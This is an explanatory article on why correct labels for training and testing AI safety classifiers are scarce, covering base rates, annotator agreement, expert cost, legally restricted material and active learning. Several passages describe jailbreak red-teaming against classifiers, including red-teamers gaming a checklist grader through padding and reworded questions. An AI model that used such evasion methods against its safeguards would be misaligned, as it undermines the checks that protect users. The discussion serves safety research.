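# The shortage of reliable labels for training AI safety classifiers

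## What safety classifiers learn from and why correct labels are scarce

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for content that a policy forbids. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers alongside the main model. A high score can block an answer, send it for a closer check or queue it for human review. The classifier is usually a language model too. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that the company has prompted or trained further to detect particular kinds of violation.

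A safety classifier learns from examples that somebody has to supply, and each example needs a label that records whether it is harmful or harmless. Correct labels are hard to get, and how hard depends partly on what the classifier has to judge.

### What the classifier reads

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of both arrangements by red-teamers, people paid or invited to try to defeat a safeguard and so find its weaknesses. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries against an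 exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but two weaknesses are too few to give a reliable ratio, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

A label has to fit what the classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues give each exchange a single label, harmful or not, but the classifier must score the answer piece by piece as it appears, and the label doesn't show where the answer became harmful. A single label can also mix up intent and content, so Berlin and Swanda (2026), in the Cisco paper *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label the two separately. When a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. The operator of a consumer chatbot may have no reason to act on it, but a company's security team may well want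 a record.

### Refusals, jailbreak detectors and misuse monitors

Developers train the guarded model itself to refuse certain requests. A classifier is separate from the model and can stop an answer that has already begun. Developers keep these layers apart on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Classifiers matter most against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

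Some newer classifiers read the internal activations of the model they guard (the numbers it computes to produce each word) instead of the text. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, so it needs usable labelled examples again with each release.

A jailbreak detector looks for the method of an attack, whatever its subject. A direct request for something forbidden contains no jailbreak, and a harmless question can be asked using a well-known one. Jailbreak detectors therefore learn from labels for how somebody asked, while content classifiers learn from labels for what they asked for. The compact classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) predicts the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy as separate tasks, and fixed rules then combine the predictions into one verdict.

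Misuse monitors look for signs of harmful activity across a user's sessions, usually after the fact. Anthropic's version summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can reveal conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that offline monitoring performs better than a real-time classifier because it isn't subject to the same limits on time and computing, but that it cannot intervene immediately.

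Companies use these names differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "misuse monitor" for a real-time system in which a fast classifier picks out messages on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model blocks the dangerous responses. That system is a safety classifier by the definitions above. OpenAI's account-level enforcement, which considers a user's pattern of behaviour before restricting or banning them, is closer to a misuse monitor.

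### The basic measures, counted on one day of traffic

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, is harmful. It pays $0.50 for an ordinary label, meaning a quick judgement by a trained reviewer. The volume, share of harm and price are all assumptions, though the share is of a plausible order, since OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

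A reviewer at this service who reads 100 exchanges and marks 3 of them harmful has produced 100 labels. Suppose an auditor rereads the batch and overturns one of the 3, and the service agrees. The ground truth for the batch, meaning the labels a developer treats as correct when training or testing a classifier, now has 2 harmful exchanges. These labels are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation system, where auditors' labels served as ground truth for checking annotators' work.

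Now suppose that the service's classifier produces these counts in a day:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of traffic that is harmful (here, 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%). Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (9,999 of 9,999,000, or 0.1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (900 of 10,899, or about 8%).

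So a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand still raises eleven false alarms for every true one, because harmless exchanges are so much more numerous. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time at this service. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited annotators. Simple agreement could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless, so they drew their audit samples from examples that annotators or the model had marked as suspect.

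The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a case. If the service keeps the same classifier but raises the threshold until 700 harmful and 2,000 harmless exchanges are flagged, recall falls to 70%, the false-positive rate falls to 0.02% and precision rises to about 26%. Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds in their red-teaming comparison based on ordinary use, at the point where the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

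### Five causes of scarcity

Computing any count in the table requires knowing which exchanges were really harmful. At least five separate obstacles make this difficult.

Harmful cases are so rare that the example service could expect to find only one if it paid $5,000 to label 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges. Individual categories are even rarer, since the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day are divided among fraud, threats, weapons and everything else the policy covers.

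Labelling examples can take skill. Most adults can recognise a threat, but few can tell whether a question about a laboratory method moves someone closer to building a weapon. A price of $0.50 is too low to pay for that expertise. OpenAI had specialists in biology and cybersecurity, as well as its own employees, validate the test cases for its real-time monitor, and it drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on mental-health conversations.

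Some material is hazardous or illegal to hold. A file of accurate weapons instructions, collected to train a classifier, would be dangerous if it leaked. In the UK, creating or possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime even if a model generated them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act allows ministers to let relevant organisations possess image generators built to make such images, for purposes such as testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a Stanford proposal for a US legal safe harbour that would let companies test their own models without fear of prosecution. Anthropic detects known abuse images by comparing image hashes (digital fingerprints) with those in existing databases. This method needs no trained classifier but cannot recognise new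 images.

People disagree about labels even when they work from the same detailed written definitions. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators such definitions and 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. For non-violent crime, three annotators did not all agree on intent in about 30% of conversations, compared with 2.3% for hate speech. HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so much of the agreement on hate speech may have been that nothing hateful was present. Experts also disagree. OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

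Labels can become outdated when traffic or policy changes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the problem as one of changing traffic, since users discover and spread new jailbreaks while ordinary requests also change. An old label may still be correct but be of little use for learning what people send today. A policy change is worse because it can immediately make a correct label wrong. Berlin and Swanda note that definitions change often and that retraining every group of annotators after each revision costs too much.

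### Labels for training and labels for testing

Developers need labels for two purposes, which have different requirements. The first is training the classifier. For this, a developer can choose the examples freely, include a much larger share of harmful ones than real traffic contains, and have a language model write many of them from a set of rules, as Anthropic does. A modest number of wrong labels will usually make the classifier somewhat less accurate but still usable.

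Developers use test labels to measure a classifier's performance, and a few wrong labels can badly distort the results. Suppose reviewers have marked 10,000 test exchanges as harmless, and the classifier's true false-positive rate is 0.1%. It should flag about 10 of them. If the reviewers overlooked 10 harmful exchanges and the classifier caught every one, the developer would count about 20 false positives. One wrong label in a thousand would be acceptable in most training sets, but here it doubles the measured false-positive rate. Recall is just as sensitive to wrong labels when the test set contains few harmful examples. If there are only 20, a single wrong label can shift measured recall by five percentage points.

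Test examples also have to be new to the classifier or model being tested. When OpenAI measured how well GPT-6 Astra itself refuses jailbreaks, it took half the prompts from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data, to see whether the model's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Classifiers need the same separation, so a scarce example used for training can't also be used in a clean test.

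A classifier's measured performance also depends on the mix of examples in the test set. OpenAI reports that the real-time safeguards on GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It measured both on a deliberately difficult collection of borderline production cases, conversations from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that it had not seen in production. Recall on live traffic could be higher or lower. Test-set precision is an even less reliable guide to live traffic. The *JailbreaksOverTime* benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries, so about one item in six is an attack. A classifier with the 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate from the table would have a precision above 99% on that mix, compared with 8% on the example service's traffic.

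More money would ease some of these shortages, because developers could find more rare cases and hire more experts. It would not lift the legal bans on possessing some material, and a third or fourth opinion on a disputed conversation may only confirm that people disagree. Anyone who builds and maintains a safety classifier needs to know which shortages engineering can remove and which will persist however good the methods become.

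## Writing the policy and getting reliable labels from people

Labelling starts with a written policy, because annotators can only apply distinctions that someone has defined. The next steps are instructions, practice rounds, audits and, if the audits go badly, a second round of labelling. Markov and colleagues documented the whole sequence for the text moderation system OpenAI used before it launched ChatGPT.

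### Categories, subcategories and borderline cases

OpenAI's policy had five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided the first three by severity and named kinds of text that annotators should allow. Under hateful content, the policy prohibited calls for violence and derogatory stereotypes but allowed neutral statements about a group and hateful speech quoted in order to comment on it. Many hard cases closely resemble violations, and annotators don't need to guess when the policy has a named category for them. Markov and colleagues report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement. Vague instructions increased it because annotators fell back on their own judgement, so the team kept adding examples and sharper definitions for borderline cases.

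The line is harder to draw in biology and requires specialists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological questions into three sets, each divided into themes and then categories. Models should refuse to answer the first set (249 prompts) for anyone. The second (149 prompts) covers research with both beneficial and dangerous uses, which verified scientists may ask about. The third (144 prompts) contains ordinary biology and harmless questions that touch on a dangerous subject, and models should always answer these. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote every prompt by hand, and the collection includes only prompts on which reviewers reached consensus over three rounds. Labels on real traffic will be messier because it includes questions on which experts disagree.

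SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested 52 models on its collection of questions and found that most of the ones they wrongly refused were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge. Its paper, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, takes this as a sign that developers need a better definition of where dangerous knowledge begins. That may be right, but models that applied a clear definition badly would make the same mistakes.

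A policy also has to handle cases its writers did not foresee. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe how they labeled Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 dataset. Annotators could choose "Other" and write an explanation, and the researchers later turned those explanations into nine additional categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. Annotators could also label ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution", so each operator can decide whether to block them. If annotators had been limited to "safe" and "unsafe", the labels would not have shown which conversations were ambiguous.

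### Calibration, audits and relabelling

In a calibration session, annotators separately label the same small batch and discuss where they disagree, and the policy's writers then revise the instructions. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six students label the same 30 prompts before finalising the guidelines. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three specialists each labelled the same 50 examples and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed on all of them. OpenAI continued to hold calibration sessions after labelling began, covering unclear edge cases and examples on which its outside annotators and in-house auditors disagreed.

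Auditors then check whether annotators are following the instructions. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this because harmful content is rare. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so an annotator who never marked one would still have almost perfect agreement.

OpenAI's auditors therefore drew 20 samples for each category. Ten were examples that annotators had labelled as violations, to find harmless text marked as harmful. The other ten were examples that the current model rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, to find violations that annotators had missed. The team scored the annotators on these samples with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

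Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 labelled violations. Among the 10 high-scoring samples, the auditor finds 6 violations, of which the annotators had marked only 4. Across all 20, the annotators marked 14 examples and were right about 12, while 14 examples were actual violations. Precision and recall are both 12/14, so F1 is about 86%. A random sample of 20 would almost certainly have contained no violations, and the auditor and annotators would have agreed on every example.

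Twenty samples still give only a rough estimate, since one changed verdict moves the score by several points. The audit also cannot detect any kind of harm that both the annotators and the model miss, because neither would put it in the sample.

To find labelling mistakes already in the training data, OpenAI split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. OpenAI flagged every example where the model's prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors read a random portion of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, annotators relabelled every flagged example.

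The method is much cheaper than relabelling the entire set. Suppose 100,000 training examples produce 2,000 contradictions, and auditors read 200 of these and find that 70 are wrong. That 35% error rate fails the batch, so annotators go back over all 2,000. At the example service's price of $0.50 a label, this costs $1,000, compared with $50,000 to relabel everything. But the cross-check works best on scattered mistakes. If annotators misread a rule in the same way throughout, both halves contain the error, both models learn it, and the cross-check misses it.

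### What happens when people inspect published labels

A developer who can't afford all this may start from a public dataset and trust its labels. Several teams have checked such labels, with discouraging results.

JailbreakHub is a collection of prompts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The Berkeley researchers who built *JailbreaksOverTime* wanted to take from it reusable jailbreaks, the kind that a user can combine with any harmful request. After removing duplicates they had 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks. A keyword search removed 1,036 of them, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Another 318 contained phrases typical of reusable jailbreaks, but only 223 passed a check by hand. The researchers then read the remaining 1,320 and sorted them into six types:

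- reusable jailbreaks with no request attached
- reusable jailbreaks with a harmful request attached
- jailbreaks that serve a single purpose
- harmful requests with no jailbreak
- benign or borderline prompts
- instructions meant for the human user

They kept only the first two types, which had 643 and 72 prompts. The paper gives the final total as 900, although its counts add up to 938. On either figure, they kept about a third of the prompts.

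Many of the rejected prompts were real jailbreaks of a narrower sort, so their labels were not false. JailbreakHub was not designed for training detectors, and labels that are good enough for studying forum culture can be wrong for a classifier.

The same researchers took their benign examples from WildChat, a collection of real users' unfiltered conversations. They ran an open model on the prompts, flagged toxic answers with OpenAI's moderation classifier, and read the 1,200 prompts that had led to those answers. They found 54 jailbreaks. If these had stayed among the 19,650 benign prompts and a detector had caught them all, its measured false-positive rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.37%. Others may remain, because the search could only find jailbreaks that drew a toxic answer from that one model.

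Ferrao and colleagues looked for labeling errors in WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset whose training prompts and answers come mostly from GPT-4. They picked prompts on which a group of small classifiers had low confidence and asked the students to label them without seeing the original labels. The label changed for 27.5% of these prompts, with somewhat more moving from safe to harmful than the other way. The share would be lower across the whole dataset because these prompts were hard ones. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the changes replaced one debatable label with another. Even so, with everything else held fixed, training on the new labels slightly raised a classifier's average F1 on outside data, from 0.800 to 0.811.

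The largest gap comes from HarmBench, whose automatic classifier many researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak worked. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) read 40 completions (model answers) that this classifier had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter test of actionable harm. With only 40 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

The other 37 may be correct by HarmBench's definition. A model can confidently go along with a harmful request but supply nothing usable. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) therefore instructed annotators to ignore polish and judge whether an answer would materially help harmful use. Because of the audit, Tehabsim and colleagues treat their detection rates as a count of attack prompts caught and make no claim about how much harm the detectors prevented.

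### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement between labelers as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model each labelled 1,050 prompt-answer pairs. All three gave the same label in 90.3% of cases, so any two of them agreed about 93.5% of the time on average. But most of the pairs were harmless, so labellers who marked pairs as harmful at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed about 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore about 0.72.

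Even that figure hides a large difference in how many pairs each person marked as harmful, 161 for one and 103 for the other. A developer who took the second person's labels as ground truth would measure a base rate more than a third lower than one who used the first person's. The paper's preferred version of kappa comes out at 0.87 because it assumes chance agreement of 50% however rare harm is. When harm is rare, that assumption restores much of the inflation in measured agreement that kappa is supposed to remove.

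The mix of examples can even make raw agreement and kappa rank two sets of labels in opposite orders. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied one written policy to answers from several sets of attacks. They were unanimous on 92% of one set, with a kappa of 0.527, and on only 80% of another, with a kappa of 0.725. The likely explanation is that nearly all the answers in the first set deserved the same label, which made unanimity easy to reach.

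| Work | What people labelled | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CourtGuard* | Answers, mostly to attack prompts | 87.7% unanimous | 0.79 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Prompts with answers | 90.3% unanimous | 0.72 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts chosen because they were difficult | Not given | 0.55 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Whole conversations | About 74% | Not given |
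| OpenAI | Answers on mental health, by clinicians | 71% to 77% | Not given |

These figures can't be used to rank the teams, because the team with the lowest kappa deliberately chose difficult prompts, and the clinicians judged whether an answer was desirable, a subtler question than whether it was harmful. But the figures do suggest a practical limit on a classifier's measured accuracy. If careful annotators disagree on a tenth of the examples, a classifier's measured error on those examples depends partly on whose labels the developer used.

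### Disagreements about facts and about policy

When two reviewers disagree about whether the procedure in an answer would work, someone who knows the subject can settle it. But reviewers may also agree on what the answer contains and disagree about whether the policy forbids it. Subject expertise can't resolve that, so whoever owns the policy has to decide.

Agreement scores do not distinguish between these. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them without asking annotators to explain their ratings, which is expensive and often unreliable. They used DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. They described each conversation with a list of features, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject", and then fitted a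 small set of rules for each annotator that predicted which combinations of features that person would call unsafe. Comparing one person's rules with rules fitted to expert labels showed where they differed.

Some annotators had not understood that they were supposed to judge the chatbot's response. They marked conversations as unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had answered safely. Better training can fix this. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a hateful remark instead of rejecting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both responses as safe, but these objections revealed a gap in the policy, which did not clearly cover either.

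A third kind of difference came from values. In one conversation the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe medical advice, while those with less education tended to call it safe. A clearer policy would make the labels consistent, but only by adopting one group's view. Using a majority vote also adopts one group's view, without anybody noticing. The evidence is exploratory, because rules fitted to 350 conversations can reflect chance patterns, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear wording and differing values are hard to tell apart.

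The pattern of disagreement is a cheaper clue to whether annotators are careless or the policy is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human labels with labels from language models and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on the texts that people also disagreed about. Random slips by annotators would not explain why the same texts caused trouble for both. A developer who sees disagreement concentrated on particular examples should probably check the instructions before replacing the annotators.

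### What expert labels cost

The students working for Ferrao and colleagues took a median of 57 seconds per ordinary label. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) puts typical pay for crowdworkers on one dataset at about $15 an hour. At that rate, 57 seconds of work costs about $0.24, so a price of $0.50 per label would leave about $0.26 for management and audits.

Specialists charge more and take longer. For *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three people with at least a master's degree and a background in psychology earned $45 an hour for work that included labelling levels of risk, compared with $25 to $30 for local research assistants. *Cost-of-Pass* cites about $100 an hour for the scientists who wrote and checked GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and estimates that an expert needs about 35 minutes to answer one, which costs $58.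 If judging a detailed technical answer takes as long, three independent opinions would cost about $175, as much as 350 ordinary labels. These figures don't cover specialists in weapons or hacking, who may well charge more.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's evaluation of weapons risks, illustrates the work involved. It tested whether a model helps people with little training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Separate panels judged the technical and operational sides of each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. A technical reviewer gave three scores for every step and two for the plan as a whole, so a five-step plan needed 17 scores. An operational reviewer gave 12. The purpose was to measure the model, but a classifier's policy on weapons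 depends on the same judgement of whether an answer brings a novice closer to success.

Cybersecurity labels are a little easier in one respect, because a reviewer can often run a piece of code and see whether it works. But the label also depends on the code's purpose. The same code may be an attack or an authorised test, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which from the text.

Expert labeling also produces datasets that need restricted access. SecureBio gives its prompts only to AI developers and verified researchers who apply for them. This keeps dangerous questions from spreading, but it also means fewer outsiders can find mistakes in the labels.

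### Material that few people may hold

The ban on possessing images of child sexual abuse obstructs nearly every step described so far. A developer can't simply send a batch to contractors for three independent opinions, keep it as a test set or publish it for others to check. The British exemption and the proposed American safe harbour are both meant for testing models, and ordinary annotation firms are still far from being able to handle such images as they handle hate speech.

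Developers have more freedom to work with written material, and both OpenAI's early policy and Aegis 2.0 have a category for sexual content involving minors, but examples are still scarce. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in WildGuardMix and found that child sexual abuse, suicide and self-harm were poorly represented. A classifier trained on that dataset would be weakest on subjects where failing to detect harmful content does some of the worst damage.

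### The cost to annotators

Reading this material for a living can harm people, and a price per label leaves out the resulting costs. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators in the US that the work had damaged their mental health.

Good labelling practice can increase annotators' and auditors' exposure to harmful text. An annotator who reads random traffic at the example service rarely sees a harmful exchange. An auditor using OpenAI's procedure reads samples that annotators or the model have already flagged as violations, so much of what they read is harmful. Having three people label each example, as Ghosh and colleagues did, means that three people have to read it instead of one.

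Developers can reduce annotators' exposure to harmful content, but this can make the data worse. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), reviewers saw only the 16.5% of model responses that an automatic trigger had flagged, so nobody would notice a harmful response that the trigger missed. Ferrao and colleagues let their students skip any prompt they did not wish to label. The students could use the same button for nonsense and duplicates, so the 11.4% of annotations that the researchers discarded does not measure how often prompts upset the students. If annotators skip the worst prompts most often, the finished dataset will underrepresent those prompts.

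### Scoring answers against a checklist

A label of harmful or harmless is too coarse for judging how much a jailbreak got out of a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used rubric grading in tests of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. A model without safety training first answered each forbidden question. A language model then used those answers to write a rubric, a checklist of the technical points that a full answer would contain. Another model compared each answer a red-teamer obtained with the checklist and gave points for the items it found.

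The red-teamers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across them. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the points of an average answer from the unguarded model. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five when answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's.

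Many of the best scores came from exploiting the checklist. Some red-teamers got the model to write at great length. Each extra paragraph of general technique could earn more points, because the grader rewarded every match and didn't penalize padding. Others watered down the question until it sounded like ordinary laboratory work. The answer then matched some of the checklist but left out much of what made the original question dangerous.

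Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts on a model with no safety training and no classifiers. Only about 16% earned a passing score, so most would have failed even without Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers attribute the low rate to red-teamers having changed the meaning of the questions so that they were no longer asking for the forbidden information.

For later tests, the researchers lowered the threshold to a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, but they also required the answer to cover at least two distinct harmful topics and a grader to confirm that it addressed the original question. These conditions make padding and rewording less useful. An expert is still needed, because the checklist records whatever the unguarded model's answers tended to contain. If that model repeats a technical error, the grader will reward the error and may mark down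 an answer that gets the point right.

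## Finding rare harmful cases in real traffic

Before annotators can label harmful examples, a developer has to find some, and the cost of the search depends on how rare they are.

### Published base rates

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%.

Newer figures measure signs of distress, which need not break any rule. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the same work, gives the share of weekly users who show these signs as 0.07%. The rate for users is seven times the rate for messages, presumably because most users send many messages a week and one with these signs is enough for a user to be counted.

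*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports much higher rates. Automatic detectors marked 3% to 4% of Perplexity conversations and 11% to 13% of Grok conversations as toxic. Toxicity is a broader category than threats, and a long conversation has many chances to contain it. False positives may also raise these rates. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations adds almost one percentage point to the measured rate, a hundred times the example service's base rate.

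| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |
| Markov and colleagues | Prompts with hateful threats | 0.017% |
| Markov and colleagues | Prompts involving self-harm | 0.04% |
| heise online | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Markov and colleagues | Random samples that violate any category | 3.4% |
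| *ShareChat* | Conversations that detectors mark as toxic, by platform | 3% to 13% |

OpenAI's moderation figures differ by a factor of 200, depending on whether they cover one narrow category or all categories. A developer can use another company's base rate only if it also adopts that company's policy and unit of counting.

### The cost of searching at random

Suppose the example service wants 500 harmful exchanges to train a classifier. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about 5 million random exchanges, which would cost $2.5 million at $0.50 each. If each label took 57 seconds, the median for the students who worked for Ferrao and colleagues, 40 people would have to work full-time for a year.

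The best selection method that Markov and colleagues tested produced samples up to 22 times richer in harmful content than random ones. At that rate, the service would need about 227,000 labels, costing $114,000. For some categories the samples were only ten times richer, which would raise the requirement to 500,000 labels, costing $250,000.

A service that already had a good classifier could search much more cheaply. The hypothetical classifier with 90% recall flags 10,899 exchanges a day, of which 900 are harmful, so reviewers could collect 500 harmful exchanges by labelling about 6,000 flagged ones, for $3,000. But the classifier already catches all 500, so training on them would do little to help it catch the cases it misses.

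### How active learning chooses examples

In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which examples people label next. OpenAI's procedure repeats five steps:

1. Take a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information and score every item with the latest classifier.
2. Select candidates in three parallel streams: some at random, some with high scores for a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
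3. Combine the streams and reweight the candidates for variety.
4. Have people label the selected items.
5. Retrain the classifier with the new labels and start again.

The high-scoring stream supplies likely violations. The classifier is least certain about items near 0.5, so labeling them should improve it the most. These items also include many violations, since about half would be violations if the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities. The random stream keeps part of the training data similar to real traffic. It is also the only stream that can find harm the classifier confidently scores as safe, and developers need labels on randomly sampled items to estimate how much harm a classifier misses.

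Reweighting stops one common kind of traffic from filling the batch. OpenAI grouped candidates by metadata and sampled each group in proportion to the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 candidates and another had 100, the larger group would get ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times. OpenAI also changed the mix of streams as traffic shifted and different categories became the priority.

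### OpenAI's test against random sampling

To find out whether this was worth the trouble, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, once with active learning and once with random sampling. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained a classifier, tested it on about 5,500 samples of real traffic, used it to score 500,000 more, and chose about 2,000 of those to label and add to the training set. The samples that the two methods selected had very different contents:

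| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

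About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning violated at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Most of those violations were sexual content, and fewer than one in a hundred of the actively chosen samples were hateful threats.

The headline ratio of 22 is uncertain. If each method selected about 6,000 samples over three rounds, the random run found about 2 hateful threats and the active run about 40. If the random run had found one more or one fewer, the ratio would have been roughly 13 or 40. The ratio for violence, almost 21, is more reliable because the random run found about 29 examples.

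Finding more violations also produced better classifiers. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1, for a perfect classifier. Active learning led to larger gains in every category, and they put the improvement for rare categories at up to tenfold. A tenfold improvement has to start from a score of 0.1 or below, where a classifier is close to useless. The scores for the rarest categories may also be rough, because if the 5,500 test samples were selected at random, only about 5 would have involved self-harm.

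A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much labels from real traffic can improve a classifier. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, but a further 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. At $0.50 each, those 60,000 labels would cost $30,000.

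### Why the best choice changes with the budget

A developer with very few labels may do better to start with clear examples and leave the uncertain ones for later. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain why with a simple model. They divide the data into an easy region, which contains a share *p* of all cases, and a hard region with the rest. A classifier with *m* labels in the easy region has an error there of *E*(*m*). In the hard region each label is worth only a fraction α as much, so the total error is

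*p* · *E*(*m*₁) + (1 − *p*) · *E*(α*m*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions.

In their example, 80% of cases are easy, a hard label counts as a tenth of an easy one, and *E*(*m*) = *e*⁻ᵐ. At the start, an extra easy label reduces the total error 40 times as fast as an extra hard one. But the easy region soon has little error left to remove. If labels have so far followed the natural 80:20 split, an extra label of either kind reduces the error equally at a total of about 4.7 labels, and after that a hard label reduces it more. The total is this small because the example is simplified, but the switch also occurs under more general conditions.

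A classifier trained on a handful of labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so its scores near 0.5 may mean very little. Hacohen and colleagues therefore ignore the scores at first. They group unlabelled images into one cluster for each label they plan to collect, then label the most typical image in each cluster. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, choosing images this way let them train a classifier to 93.2% accuracy with only ten labels, because the training method also learned from the unlabelled images.

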